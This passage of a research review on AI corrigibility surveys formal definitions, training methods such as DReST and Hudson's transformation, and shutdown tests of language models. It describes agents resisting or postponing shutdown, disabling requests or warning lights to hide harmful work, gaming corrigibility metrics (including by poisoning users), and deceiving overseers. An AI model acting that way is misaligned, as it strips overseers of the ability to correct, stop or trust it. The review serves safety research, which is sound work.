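| | Direct route | Detour to block requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests take effect | 5 | 9 |
| Goal is guaranteed | 10 | 9 |

The best action is the detour in the first row and the direct route in the second, so this goal is not corrigible.

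Hudson first makes a short-sighted copy of the original goal, as a step towards a corrigible one. Under the copy, each action is immediately rewarded with the total long-run reward expected from it under the original goal, and nothing that happens later counts. The agent now gets 5 as soon as it chooses the direct route and 9 as soon as it chooses the detour, so it still takes the detour. Hudson acknowledges that actions that protect the original goal remain attractive to the agent, but for their own sake instead of as a means to later rewards. The finished method scores each action as if the agent had refused every update, which makes the direct route worth 10 again.

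Hudson doesn't discuss whether the short-sighted copy's goal is corrigible under the definition, but the formula implies that it is. The definition treats a goal as a fixed reward function and a discount rate for future rewards. The guarantee changes only what happens after an action. The short-sighted agent's reward depends on its situation and its action, and it ignores what happens next, so the scores stay at 5 and 9 and the detour is best with or without the guarantee. The goal therefore counts as corrigible, even though it leads the agent to press a button that stops people from shutting it down.

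This conclusion depends on keeping the scores fixed. Hudson's method calculated them assuming that requests take effect. If the designer recalculates them with the guarantee in place, they become 10 and 9, the best action changes, and the copy fails. Hudson may have intended the scores to be recalculated, because the proof that the finished goal is corrigible includes a reason why the guarantee doesn't affect its rewards, which would be unnecessary if the rewards were fixed by definition.

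Recalculating the scores excludes the short-sighted copy but makes the result depend on where the numbers came from. Another designer could type in the scores of 5 and 9 by hand. That agent would behave exactly the same way, but there would be nothing to recalculate, so its goal would pass.

Requiring the agent's goal to be "basic" in Hudson's sense would exclude the short-sighted copy, but it would also exclude Hudson's finished goal. A basic goal places no value in itself on which goal the agent has. The short-sighted copy isn't basic in general, because its rewards are predictions of how well the original goal will do, and those predictions depend on which goal the agent goes on to pursue. The same is true of Hudson's finished goal.

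The second desideratum from Soares and colleagues is simpler and excludes both the copy and the version typed in by hand. The agent must have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button, whether because blocking the button serves another goal or because the agent is rewarded for doing so.

### Deciding what counts as shutdown

All these repairs assume that designers can say what it means for an agent to shut down. An agent that runs on one computer and has hardly interacted with the outside world can save its state to disk and turn off the power. Soares and colleagues ask what should happen if the agent has begun to construct a building. It may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling the machinery at once, but if it has to take down what it has started to build, parts of the agent will keep running for hours or days.

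They also warn that an agent might find a perverse way to follow a rule that requires it to dispose of dangerous materials. For instance, if the rule lets the agent keep running until the site is safe, the agent could keep a few drums of solvent there so that the cleanup never ends.

Carey and Everitt point out that switching an agent off may be ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents, and people may be doing some of that work. Holtman imagines an agent that pays for a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which the agent puts in its cars. When people press the button, the agent will probably stop paying for the club. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or must stop the members from starting another one with their own money.

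Holtman suggests using something like property rights to separate what belongs to the agent from what doesn't. Stopping could then mean reducing simple physical quantities, such as motion and energy use, in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This would leave the club alone, but it would also let a factory keep running if the agent had given it away the day before. Physical quantities can also be a bad guide to safety. By these measures, a chemical plant would seem thoroughly shut down once its cooling pumps had stopped, even if it was about to overheat.

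People could instead write a shutdown procedure for each piece of equipment in advance. A crane might have to lower its load and then cut its power within ten minutes. This leaves the agent little room to decide what shutdown means, but it works only for equipment that people already understand. If the agent designs a new machine, it may have to write the shutdown procedure too, and its overseers would need to check that procedure before letting it build the machine.

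## Adding a requirement of usefulness

An agent that is always off can meet a definition of corrigibility even if the definition specifies exactly what counts as shutdown. To exclude that agent, the definition must also require useful work. Soares and colleagues, Thornley, and Carey and Everitt each add this requirement differently, and later researchers have turned it into scores they can measure in experiments.

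### Three ways to require work

The fifth desideratum of Soares and colleagues requires the agent to maximise U_N, the utility function for its normal task, except where the other four desiderata apply. This excludes an idle agent whenever working scores higher than idling under U_N. But U_N is only the programmers' first attempt at specifying what they want. If it contains a mistake, the agent must still maximise it until somebody presses the shutdown button.

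Thornley instead asks that agents "otherwise pursue goals competently". This wording doesn't specify which goals the agent should have or how well it must pursue them. An agent whose only goal is to stay motionless pursues that goal perfectly by doing nothing. The looseness is reasonable in a statement of the problem, but a designer has to specify both the goals and the standard of competence before testing or proving anything.

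Carey and Everitt build the requirement into the algorithm mentioned earlier, which they call constrained optimisation. For a given reward function, R, it returns the policy that maximises

E[R], subject to
P(the human is vigilant) = 1,
P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, and
E[U with S=0 imposed] ≥ 0.

Their Proposition 19 states that the policy the algorithm returns is shutdown instructable as long as at least one policy meets the constraints. The proof is immediate, because the constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability. The algorithm returns an idle policy only if no other qualifying policy earns more reward.

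However, R may differ from what the human wants. Suppose R is the average number of tasks completed in the earlier warning-light example, where nine in ten tasks are good and a light shows the overseer which ones are harmful.

| Policy | Tasks completed (R) | Human's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the light working | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Disconnects the light | 1 | +0.6 |

Both policies meet all three constraints, so the algorithm chooses the one that disconnects the light, because it earns more reward for work. The definition already allowed an agent to hide this evidence, and the reward now gives it an incentive to do so.

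The same reward has the opposite effect if half the tasks are harmful. Without a working light, a vigilant overseer would have to stop every task, so the agent would complete none. With the light working, the agent completes half the tasks, so the algorithm leaves the light alone. Rewarding an agent for the amount of work it does can therefore encourage it to inform its overseer when the work is dangerous and to withhold information when the work is usually safe.

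Setting R equal to U would solve this, but only for a designer who already knew U.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's theorems show that an agent has a reason to manipulate its shutdown button if it prefers a longer run to a shorter one, or the reverse. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to train agents that have no such preference. They call their target POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is one run of the agent from start to shutdown.

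In behavioural terms, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it can have either, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley's fact-finding agent would always choose five facts over three if both runs were the same length. It would choose at random between three facts in a short run and five in a long one, and would still do so if the long run offered six. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, so Thornley's second theorem, which assumes complete preferences, doesn't apply to it.

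This might suggest that the agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley and colleagues reply that an agent in the real world can rarely choose exactly how long it will run. Its actions only make some lengths more likely than others. They argue that an agent that satisfies POST and some other plausible conditions will never give anything up to change those probabilities.

For example, suppose an agent will produce 10 units of work in a short run and 100 in a long one, and both lengths are equally likely. It can block its off switch, which raises the chance of a long run to 90%, but the effort reduces its output by 1 in either case. An agent that maximises expected output would block the switch, because its average would rise from 55 to

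0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90.

An agent that satisfies POST compares 9 with 10 and 99 with 100. It loses either way, so it leaves the switch alone.

The argument works only if resistance has some downside for the agent, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to avoid blocking the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises another objection, that an agent making decisions this way treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed.

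### Training agents to choose at random

With an ordinary reward, an agent that can earn more in a long run will learn to choose long runs. Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) to prevent this. The agent plays a series of rounds in the same environment and can't tell one round from another. In round i, a coin of value c earns it

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

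Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, since collecting everything available is worth the same in a run of any length. The factor with λ reduces the reward for lengths the agent has already chosen often. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent collects everything it can. If it chose a short run in the first round, a second short run is worth 0.949 and a long one 1.054.

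The agent would do best by alternating, but it can't do this deliberately because it doesn't know which round it is in. Its total reward over two rounds is 1.949 if it always chooses the same length, and 2.001 on average if it chooses at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that with more than one round, any policy that maximises this reward gets the highest possible scores for both Neutrality and Usefulness.

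They define the two scores as follows:

Neutrality(π) = −Σ P(L=l) × log₂ P(L=l)

Usefulness(π) = Σ P(L=l) × E[C | L=l] / max E[C | L=l]

L is the length of the run, C is the value of the coins collected (with later coins counting for less), and each sum covers all possible lengths. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that splits its choices 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness compares what the agent collects in runs of each length with the most that any policy could collect in that length, averaged across lengths and weighted by how often the agent chooses each one.

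An idle agent collects nothing and has a Usefulness of 0. An agent that wandered aimlessly could still score well on Neutrality, so an evaluator needs both scores.

### Results in gridworlds and language models

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves from square to square. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown by another four. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and collects the best available coin in either case.

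Agents trained in nine gridworlds learned to be both useful and neutral. Learning to collect coins effectively didn't take many more rounds than it did with a conventional reward. However, the agents learned what to do in each situation separately, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would behave in an unfamiliar place.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) went on to train neural networks and tested them on gridworlds they had not seen before. They also fine-tuned two small language models, meaning that they gave already trained models some further training. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results, where PPO and A2C are two standard methods for training agents:

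| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gridworld agent trained with A2C | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To the researchers' surprise, agents trained with DReST had 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher Usefulness in unfamiliar gridworlds than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The ordinary agents did better in the gridworlds used for training, so DReST may have helped mainly by making the agents less specialised.

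The language models had an easier task. Each prompt listed four options: the best and worst short runs and the best and worst long runs. The probability that Qwen gave to the long runs fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% afterwards, and the trained model almost never chose either of the worst options.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept a lower score to avoid shutdown. In 500 new prompts, one option made a longer run more likely but lowered the score for a run of any given length. The kind of agent Thornley wants would never choose this option. Training reduced the average probability of choosing it from 62% to 30% for Qwen, and from 42% to 23% for Llama. It was the most likely choice in more than half the prompts before training, and in fewer than 1% afterwards.

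This is a large improvement for a short course of training, but a model that chooses according to these probabilities would still, about a quarter of the time, accept a lower score to delay shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have raised its score for every length, so it gave up useful work for no benefit.

POST doesn't rule out building subagents either. According to a reply in the comments on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an agent would build them if this looked worthwhile for every run length, but it wouldn't give up anything to hide them, so people would probably notice.

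### Thorstad's performance objection

Thorstad argues that Usefulness leaves out much of what makes an agent useful. An agent can often do more good by running for longer, but its score depends only on how its results compare with what was possible in the time it chose. Thorstad likens this to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept your money. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

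Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100.

| Agent | Average coins | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the long run | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Splits evenly between the two | 50.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always chooses the short run | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Splits evenly, but ignores the coin in short runs | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first three agents have full Usefulness, although one collects a hundred times as much as another. An agent that ignores the single coin in short runs collects only half a coin less on average, but its Usefulness is halved.

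Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. An agent that splits evenly between two lengths collects at least half of what it could have had, but with ten lengths it collects about a tenth if only the longest offers anything worthwhile.

Thornley and colleagues knew about this problem, as Thorstad acknowledges. They agree in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But an agent could get the highest score on that measure only by always choosing the long run. It would then prefer long runs and might resist shutdown. They also reject an agent that always chooses the short run, because it might behave badly to be shut down sooner.

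This is a good reason not to train agents to maximise expected coins, but expected coins are still worth reporting, since people deciding whether to use an agent will want to know how much work it does.

The size of the loss in practice would depend on who controls the agent's running time. If people decide when it stops, a neutral agent can do its best with the time it has and lose nothing. The loss arises when the agent has to act to keep itself running. For instance, a cleaning robot may need to spend ten minutes at its charger. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot would refuse to charge, because that means giving up cleaning time to make a longer run more likely. The designers could avoid this by counting only shutdowns ordered by people, but they would have to build that distinction into the training.

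### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

The method in Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* is meant to avoid this loss by changing how an agent's goal treats requests. The main example is a gridworld version of the earlier choice. The agent can take a direct route to a target, across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or make a detour to a button that disables these requests.

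With no special training, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any shutdown request. If the designers ban refusal, it has a reason to take a detour and press the button first. If they reward it for accepting shutdown, it has a reason to keep returning to the tile until it triggers a request. The designers want it to go straight to the target but accept a shutdown request if one comes.

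The transformation has four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse requests, so that every action has a version that refuses them and a version that accepts them.
2. Work out how much reward the agent could expect in the long run from the refusing version of each action, under its original goal.
3. Pay the agent that amount as soon as it chooses either version, and have it ignore all later rewards.
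4. Add a small bonus for choosing the accepting version.

The values below use the earlier numbers (10 for reaching the target, 9 after the detour, and a 50% chance of a request on the direct route) and a bonus of 1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
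| Detour, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

The detour is pointless if the agent can refuse requests without penalty, because refusing already protects its goal. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. The agent gets the bonus for choosing to accept requests, whether or not one arrives, so the bonus doesn't encourage it to seek them.

Hudson proves in Theorem 3.1 that the transformation makes any basic goal (one that is indifferent to which goal the agent has) corrigible without reducing performance. The result about performance also requires that an action have the same effects on the world whichever goal the agent has. The transformed agent can then expect to do as well under the original goal as the original agent would, until the first request. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal would lead to better performance if the agent were guaranteed to keep its goal.

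The condition could fail if people treat agents differently because of their goals. Hudson expects this to help the transformed agent, because people would probably be more willing to cooperate with it. More seriously, the method gives the agent a working way to refuse shutdown and relies on the agent not to use it. If training instils the transformed goal imperfectly, the agent may refuse requests it could not otherwise have refused. The method also doesn't discourage the agent from blocking requests in other ways that carry no penalty, so the designers have to make sure that each of these carries at least a small one.

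The theorem guarantees performance only by the standard of the original goal. If that goal rewards doing nothing, the transformed agent will do nothing. If it rewards something harmful, the agent will pursue that until somebody asks it to stop.

### How the transformation performed

Hudson's first experiment added a second shutdown tile that people had not approved as a way of sending requests. The agent was supposed to disable that tile, go to the target, and accept any request from the approved tile, which sent one 90% of the time. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. These are the results when both tiles were active:

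| Training | Reached the target | Disabled approved requests | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 87.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Refusal banned | 48.4% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Large reward for accepting shutdown | 85.9% | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 10.9% | 3.1% | 89.1% |

The transformed agent rarely reached the target because it usually received a request and obeyed it. To check that it could do the task, Hudson also tested it with the approved tile switched off, a test that an always-off agent would have failed. The transformed agent then reached the target every time, while the ordinary agent did so 98.4% of the time.

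Banning refusal led most agents to disable the requests, as predicted. But the agents given a large reward for accepting shutdown did not go back to the tile to trigger requests. They mostly refused shutdown, much like the ordinary agents. The experiment supports Hudson's argument against banning refusal better than the argument against rewarding acceptance.

In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, agents that couldn't refuse updates almost entirely avoided the supervised fruit. Their harvest of ripe fruit was also a third smaller than that of ordinary agents, so banning refusal made them both less useful and harder to correct.

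The transformed agents accepted about 98% of updates when fruit was plentiful and 95% when it was scarce. Agents with a large reward for accepting updates accepted almost as many when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% when it was scarce. *Corrigibility Transformation* is inconsistent about whether these agents sought updates. According to the main text, they often ignored ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, but according to an appendix, they did not.

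Hudson also described the transformed goal in a prompt to three language models. They almost entirely stopped disabling a monitor that could shut them down, and they passed their coding tests about as often as before.

### Shutdown tests of language models

Hudson measured both task performance and acceptance of shutdown, but some shutdown tests measure only acceptance. A model may do well on those tests even if it does nothing, or if it would resist shutdown but doesn't know how.

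Thorstad reports that in Schlatter and colleagues' test with maths problems, a model counted as resisting if it answered more problems after the shutdown warning. By this criterion, neither a model that gives up after the warning nor one that tries and fails to get around the shutdown script counts as resisting. The three models that resisted most of the time were also the most capable of the thirteen. Some of the others may have been willing to stop, but the score can't distinguish them from models that couldn't find a way to continue.

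Misunderstanding can also make a model look resistant to shutdown. In the Google DeepMind test, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ended the resistance with a clearer instruction, which told the models to allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next task. According to Thorstad, the resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is the opposite of what you would expect from a strong drive for self-preservation.

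The instruction to keep asking may help distinguish compliance from inactivity, because a model has to run a command to follow it and won't do so if it has stopped working.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) show how to turn any recording of an AI agent at work into a shutdown test. They cut the recording off partway through, insert a shutdown request and see how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check whether the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and recordings of real developers' sessions.

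The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any of the three settings.

Some failures seem to come from the models' efforts to be useful. On the developers' sessions, the most common explanation, given in about a quarter of failures, was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, failures generally became more common later in the recording, and in about one in seven the model explained that it had nearly finished. When warned about its budget, one model tried to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

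But these tests don't measure task success. Biyani and colleagues block the models' task commands, so the results don't show whether a model could have finished the task. They record an empty reply as "no decision", which is included in the total but not counted as non-compliance. A model that always returned an empty reply would therefore get a perfect score of 0% non-compliance, and so would one that stopped at every request.

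The scoring can also be too harsh. In the developers' sessions, 18.5% of the failures with a recorded reason came from models that agreed to stop but used the command for postponing shutdown. Some of these models may have meant to comply but chosen the wrong command.

An additional experiment does detect models that stop too easily. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working, and gave them no way to check whether a request was genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fake requests, while Qwen stopped for none. Under similar conditions on Terminal-Bench, Gemini failed to comply with 4% of genuine requests and Qwen with 47.5%. Qwen may therefore have resisted the fake requests because it tends to resist shutdown requests in general, and Gemini may have complied with genuine ones partly because it tends to stop no matter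 who asks.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they test only what happens after a request arrives. A model that manipulated its operator into never making a request would appear fully compliant.

A more complete test would run each task with no shutdown request, with a genuine one, and with a fake one. The model should stop only for the genuine request and otherwise finish the task. An idle model would fail to finish the task, and one that stopped for anyone would fail when the request was fake. To check whether the model is able to avoid shutdown, the testers could also instruct it to do so in a sandbox. If it can't, its compliance in the other runs is weak evidence about what a more capable model would do.

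## What the strongest definitions still leave out

A model could pass all three of those runs and still fall short of what people mean by corrigibility. The same is true of an agent that meets shutdown instructability, the most demanding of Carey and Everitt's definitions. The definition's conditions are hard to check, and real overseers can't meet them perfectly. It also leaves out much of the informal idea, such as reporting faults and asking before doing something strange.

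### Conditions that depend on human values

Checking vigilance and caution exactly requires knowing the human's true utility, U. A designer who knew U that well would have little need to correct the agent, although obedience would still help if people later changed their minds. Carey and Everitt therefore accept that an algorithm that needs U as an input is not a satisfactory solution.

They reply that the definition can still serve as a target for methods that don't require a full account of human values. AI advisers could support vigilance by debating a plan's merits in front of the overseer, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could support it by detecting lies. Designers could support caution by penalising large or irreversible effects.

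This reply is more convincing for vigilance, because the overseer can supply the values. In the running example, nobody has to specify whether a harmful task does 3 or 30 units of harm to the human. If the agent truthfully reports which tasks are harmful and the overseer stops them, the overseer is vigilant in both cases.

The overseer can also stop the agent when in doubt. Suppose they can't tell good tasks from harmful ones, and don't know whether a harmful task is worth −0.5 or −3. Letting the agent continue is worth +0.25 on average in the first case and −1 in the second. An overseer who always stops the agent is vigilant in both cases and gives up at most 0.25.

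It is harder for an agent to be cautious without knowing what matters to people. A penalty on physical changes would be small for deleting the only photograph of someone's grandmother and large for repainting their fence. A penalty on irreversible changes would apply to deleting the photograph, but it might be just as large for deleting spam.

### Why lapses matter

Carey and Everitt require that the overseer be certain to stay vigilant, because a single lapse could be arbitrarily harmful, but real overseers lapse. Someone who catches 99.9% of the occasions that call for a shutdown request has only a 37% chance of catching 1,000 in a row.

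Many rules for automated systems nevertheless depend on human attention. *The Law of Stop* cites Green's study of 41 oversight policies, which found that the policies make the use of algorithms seem legitimate by relying on a check that people can't perform. The person on the front line then takes the blame without real control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that supervision can remove much of the benefit of an agent that works by itself.

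One solution is for the machine to stop itself and then call a person. This is compatible with shutdown instructability, because an agent that has already stopped doesn't need a vigilant overseer. *The Law of Stop* also points out that certified flight-control systems sometimes override the pilot, but an agent that overrode a request to stop would fail the obedience condition.

A weaker guarantee survives occasional lapses. Let p be the probability that the human ought to request shutdown but doesn't, and let M be the most that continuing can cost them compared with stopping. Each lapse costs at most M on average, and the earlier proof that shutdown-instructable policies are beneficial still covers every other situation. If the agent is obedient and cautious, then

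E[U] ≥ −p × M.

In the running example, M is 3. If an informed overseer misses 5% of the harmful tasks, p is 0.025, so the human loses at most 0.075 on average. In fact the human gains 0.425 on average, because the good tasks more than make up for the lapses. But for an agent in charge of a chemical plant, M might be a million, and the same lapse rate would guarantee only an average loss of no more than 25,000.

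This guarantee also requires the designer to keep p low when the agent can influence it. If a designer relaxed Carey and Everitt's constrained optimisation so that the human had to be vigilant only 99% of the time, the algorithm would let vigilance lapse on the occasions when avoiding shutdown earned the most reward, even if those were the most harmful ones. Carey and Everitt leave to future work the question of when existing methods come close enough to certainty.

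### What the agent does and what it is trying to do

Suppose a chatbot tells its user a hundred lies to keep them talking. The user sees through every one and, as soon as the conversation is no longer worthwhile, asks the chatbot to stop, which it does. The chatbot is obedient, its user is vigilant, and shutting it down does no harm, so it is shutdown instructable with this user. But it is not corrigible in the informal sense of Soares and colleagues, because it keeps trying to deceive the person it answers to.

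The case for judging intentions is that failed attempts to deceive are a warning. A chatbot that fails to deceive one sceptical person might still deceive a more trusting user, or succeed after an upgrade that makes it more persuasive.

People can lose control of an agent that never meant to take it from them, as when a shopping assistant's sales pitch confuses its customers. Intentions are also hard to define. A chatbot may mislead people simply because its training rewarded phrases that kept them talking, and it is unclear whether this counts as trying to deceive, a question that Carey and Everitt's approach avoids.

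A behavioural definition can rule out more failed attempts at corrigibility if it has to hold for many different overseers, including tired and gullible ones. The lying chatbot and the shopping assistant would then fail. In principle, the definition would also rule out an agent that behaved well only during testing, because a policy covers what the agent would do in every situation. But testers can try only some of those situations, so evidence about an agent's intentions would still help them predict what it would do in the rest.

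### Respecting the button and little else

Max Harms, who wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal, describes a paperclip-making agent with utility indifference and access to a biological weapon that would kill everyone. The agent gains nothing by preventing people from pressing its shutdown button, but they could interfere with its plans in other ways, such as by taking back its steel. It therefore releases the weapon, and as a side effect nobody is left to press the button.

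The desiderata that forbid incentives to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button allow this agent, but caution rules it out because shutting the agent down after the attack would leave the human far below the neutral level.

A less destructive agent can meet all three of Carey and Everitt's conditions and still ignore problems that a corrigible agent would deal with. Suppose an agent that usually does good work notices that its activity log has stopped recording, but carries on without repairing it or telling anyone. The agent would still shut down on request, and its past work gives the overseer a sound reason to let it continue. But Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and without the log nobody can check later what the agent did.

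Corrigible behaviour can also depend on small judgements that a shutdown test would not measure. In an example from *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door and tells its owner, because the owner can warm the food up later if closing the door was a mistake, whereas food left in an open refrigerator may spoil. In another example, an owner tells an agent to throw away everything in the pantry, and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. The paper does not count this agent as corrigible, because it pursued an aim of its own instead of carrying out the instruction.

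Harms argues that designers can't produce these behaviours by adding requirements one at a time, because the requirements depend on each other. People can't reliably shut an agent down unless it keeps its controls working, tells them what they need to know and lets them repair its faults. Harms compares the piecemeal approach to building an animal by growing each organ separately.

Nayebi's five ranked scores are some evidence against this because they combine deference, honesty and a working off switch, though only in a simple model. Thorstad can also reasonably leave honesty and repair out of an argument about whether AI systems will resist shutdown, but a designer who wants a corrigible agent has to address both.

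### Turner's measure

In 2021, Alexander Turner proposed a way to measure part of the broader property. His measure covers how much people can change an agent's policy, whether or not they want to shut it down. In Turner's model, a human and an AI act in the same environment, and their actions can change each other's policies. The AI's score is the maximum possible mutual information between the human's policy now and the AI's policy at some later time.

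Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the human can reliably install any of four policies, their choice can carry 2 bits of information about what the AI will do later. An AI that disables the human before they can change anything scores 0, because it ends up with the same policy whatever the human chooses.

Several degenerate agents get full marks. In this table, the human can choose among four policies for the agent.

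| What the agent does | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Adopts the policy the human chooses | 2 |
| Adopts a different policy for each choice, but never the chosen one | 2 |
| Kills the human, then adopts the policy they chose | 2 |
| Does nothing unless someone reprograms it | 2 |
| Blocks all reprogramming | 0 |

The second agent scores 2 because the human's choice still determines its policy, even though the human never gets the policy they want. Turner acknowledges this problem and the one with the third agent. The score also doesn't account for what the human has to go through to make a change, because it takes the maximum over all the strategies people could think of, including ones they would never choose. One reader pointed out that an agent could accept new instructions only from people who first entered a torture chamber.

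Turner says that the measure captures only one part of corrigibility and that a capable AI should certainly not optimise for it. The measure is more useful for detecting a loss of control. A low score means that people have few ways to change the agent, but a high score doesn't mean that they can make it do what they want.

### Harms's measure

Harms's proposal concerns what people can achieve through the agent. It defines a corrigible agent as one that reliably gives its overseer, called the principal, the power to correct flaws in how the agent is built, what it thinks and what it does, and that tries not to cause problems the principal didn't foresee.

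In 2024, Harms turned part of this idea into a formula for a person's power:

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

The terms v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution in which simpler values are more likely. The outcome d is what happens when the person acts on v, and d′ is what happens when they act on v′. In both cases, the rest of the world, including the agent, responds as if the person's values were v′. The formula evaluates both outcomes by v, so it is meant to measure how much the person gains because the world responds to their actions.

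Harms illustrates the idea with Queen Alice, whose servants bring her food. Pizza is worth 80 to her, cake 10 and broccoli −50, an average of about 13. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. The formula gives the following results for these values.

| Servants | Value of Alice's meal | Alice's power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time, and each other food 15% of the time | 44.5 | about 31 |
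| Always bring what she orders | 70 | about 57 |
| Read her body language and always bring her favourite, ignoring her orders | 80 | 0 |

The last servants give Alice the best meals but leave her powerless, because her orders make no difference. The measure therefore excludes an agent that ignores people's requests and acts on its own judgment of what they want, even if that judgment is always right, while shutdown alignment allows such an agent.

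The agent's corrigibility score is how much it increases its principal's power, compared with doing nothing, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. This number measures how similar the principal's values are to what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. This multiplier is meant to stop the agent from brainwashing people into having values that are easier to satisfy.

Harms warned from the start that the formula had faults. An agent that followed it might avoid discussing philosophy, because the discussion could change its principal's values. It might even try to undo changes it had caused. An agent that followed a version covering many time steps could refuse to shut down because its principal might have a use for it later, or keep obeying an order after the principal had cancelled it.

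In 2025, Harms reported a much worse fault. The formula subtracts its second term, so the agent can raise its score by making d′ terrible. In that term, the person's actions always match the values that the world responds to, whereas in the first term they usually don't. The agent can therefore do best by obeying people whose actions don't match their values and ruining the world for people whose actions do.

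A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a diner is equally likely to be any of three types, each of which values a different dish at 1 and the other two at 0. The agent knows both what the diner wants and what they order. It can also serve poison, which every type values at −100.

| Agent | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves what the diner orders | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
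| Serves poison if the order matches what the diner wants, and otherwise serves the order | −32.7 | −100 | 67.3 |

The second agent scores a hundred times as much as the first. Real diners usually order what they want, so it would poison nearly all of them.

Harms considered dropping the second term, which would give the obedient agent in the example a score of 1 and the poisoner −32.7. But if the principal's instructions were unclear, the new formula would favour behaviour that suits the most common kinds of values, which might include gathering power until the instructions became clearer. Harms discarded the original measure, keeping it only as a warning.

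This correction was useful because *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, which Harms wrote with Ram Potham, had suggested using a formal measure of corrigibility as a training reward. Harms had originally warned against basing any training process on the 2024 formula. Training a powerful AI to maximise it could have rewarded the AI for ruining the world.

Harms still supports the broader proposal, which doesn't depend on this formula. It appealed partly because an almost corrigible AI might help people correct its remaining flaws. Harms now considers this less likely, because a small change to a neural network can make it much more or less corrigible, and the next improvement may require a very different network. In October 2025, Harms told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the approach was extremely dangerous, that slowing AI development would be much wiser, and that essentially nobody had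 tested the idea in practice.

### More than one correction, overseer or agent

Carey and Everitt model a single request, either to shut down or to continue. They expect a solution to this case to help with the general one, because an agent that is off is unlikely to resist further correction.

People often want to correct an agent without stopping it. Suppose an accounting agent uses the wrong exchange rate. It shuts down whenever its overseer asks, but when they switch it back on, it ignores their instruction to use the right rate. The overseer can prevent further errors only by leaving it off. To exclude this agent, a definition of corrigibility would also have to require agents to accept corrections while running.

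Empowering one person can take power away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested AI assistants in simple grid environments that a user shared with a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's power while helping its user in between 27% and 96% of the environments, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. A measure based on one principal's power, like Harms's, would not count the bystander's loss unless it affected the principal.

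*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are corrigible individually may not be corrigible as a group. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), extended the off-switch game to several agents and found that in particular cases a designer could make the agents corrigible by making them suitably uncertain about which game they were playing and how rational the human was.

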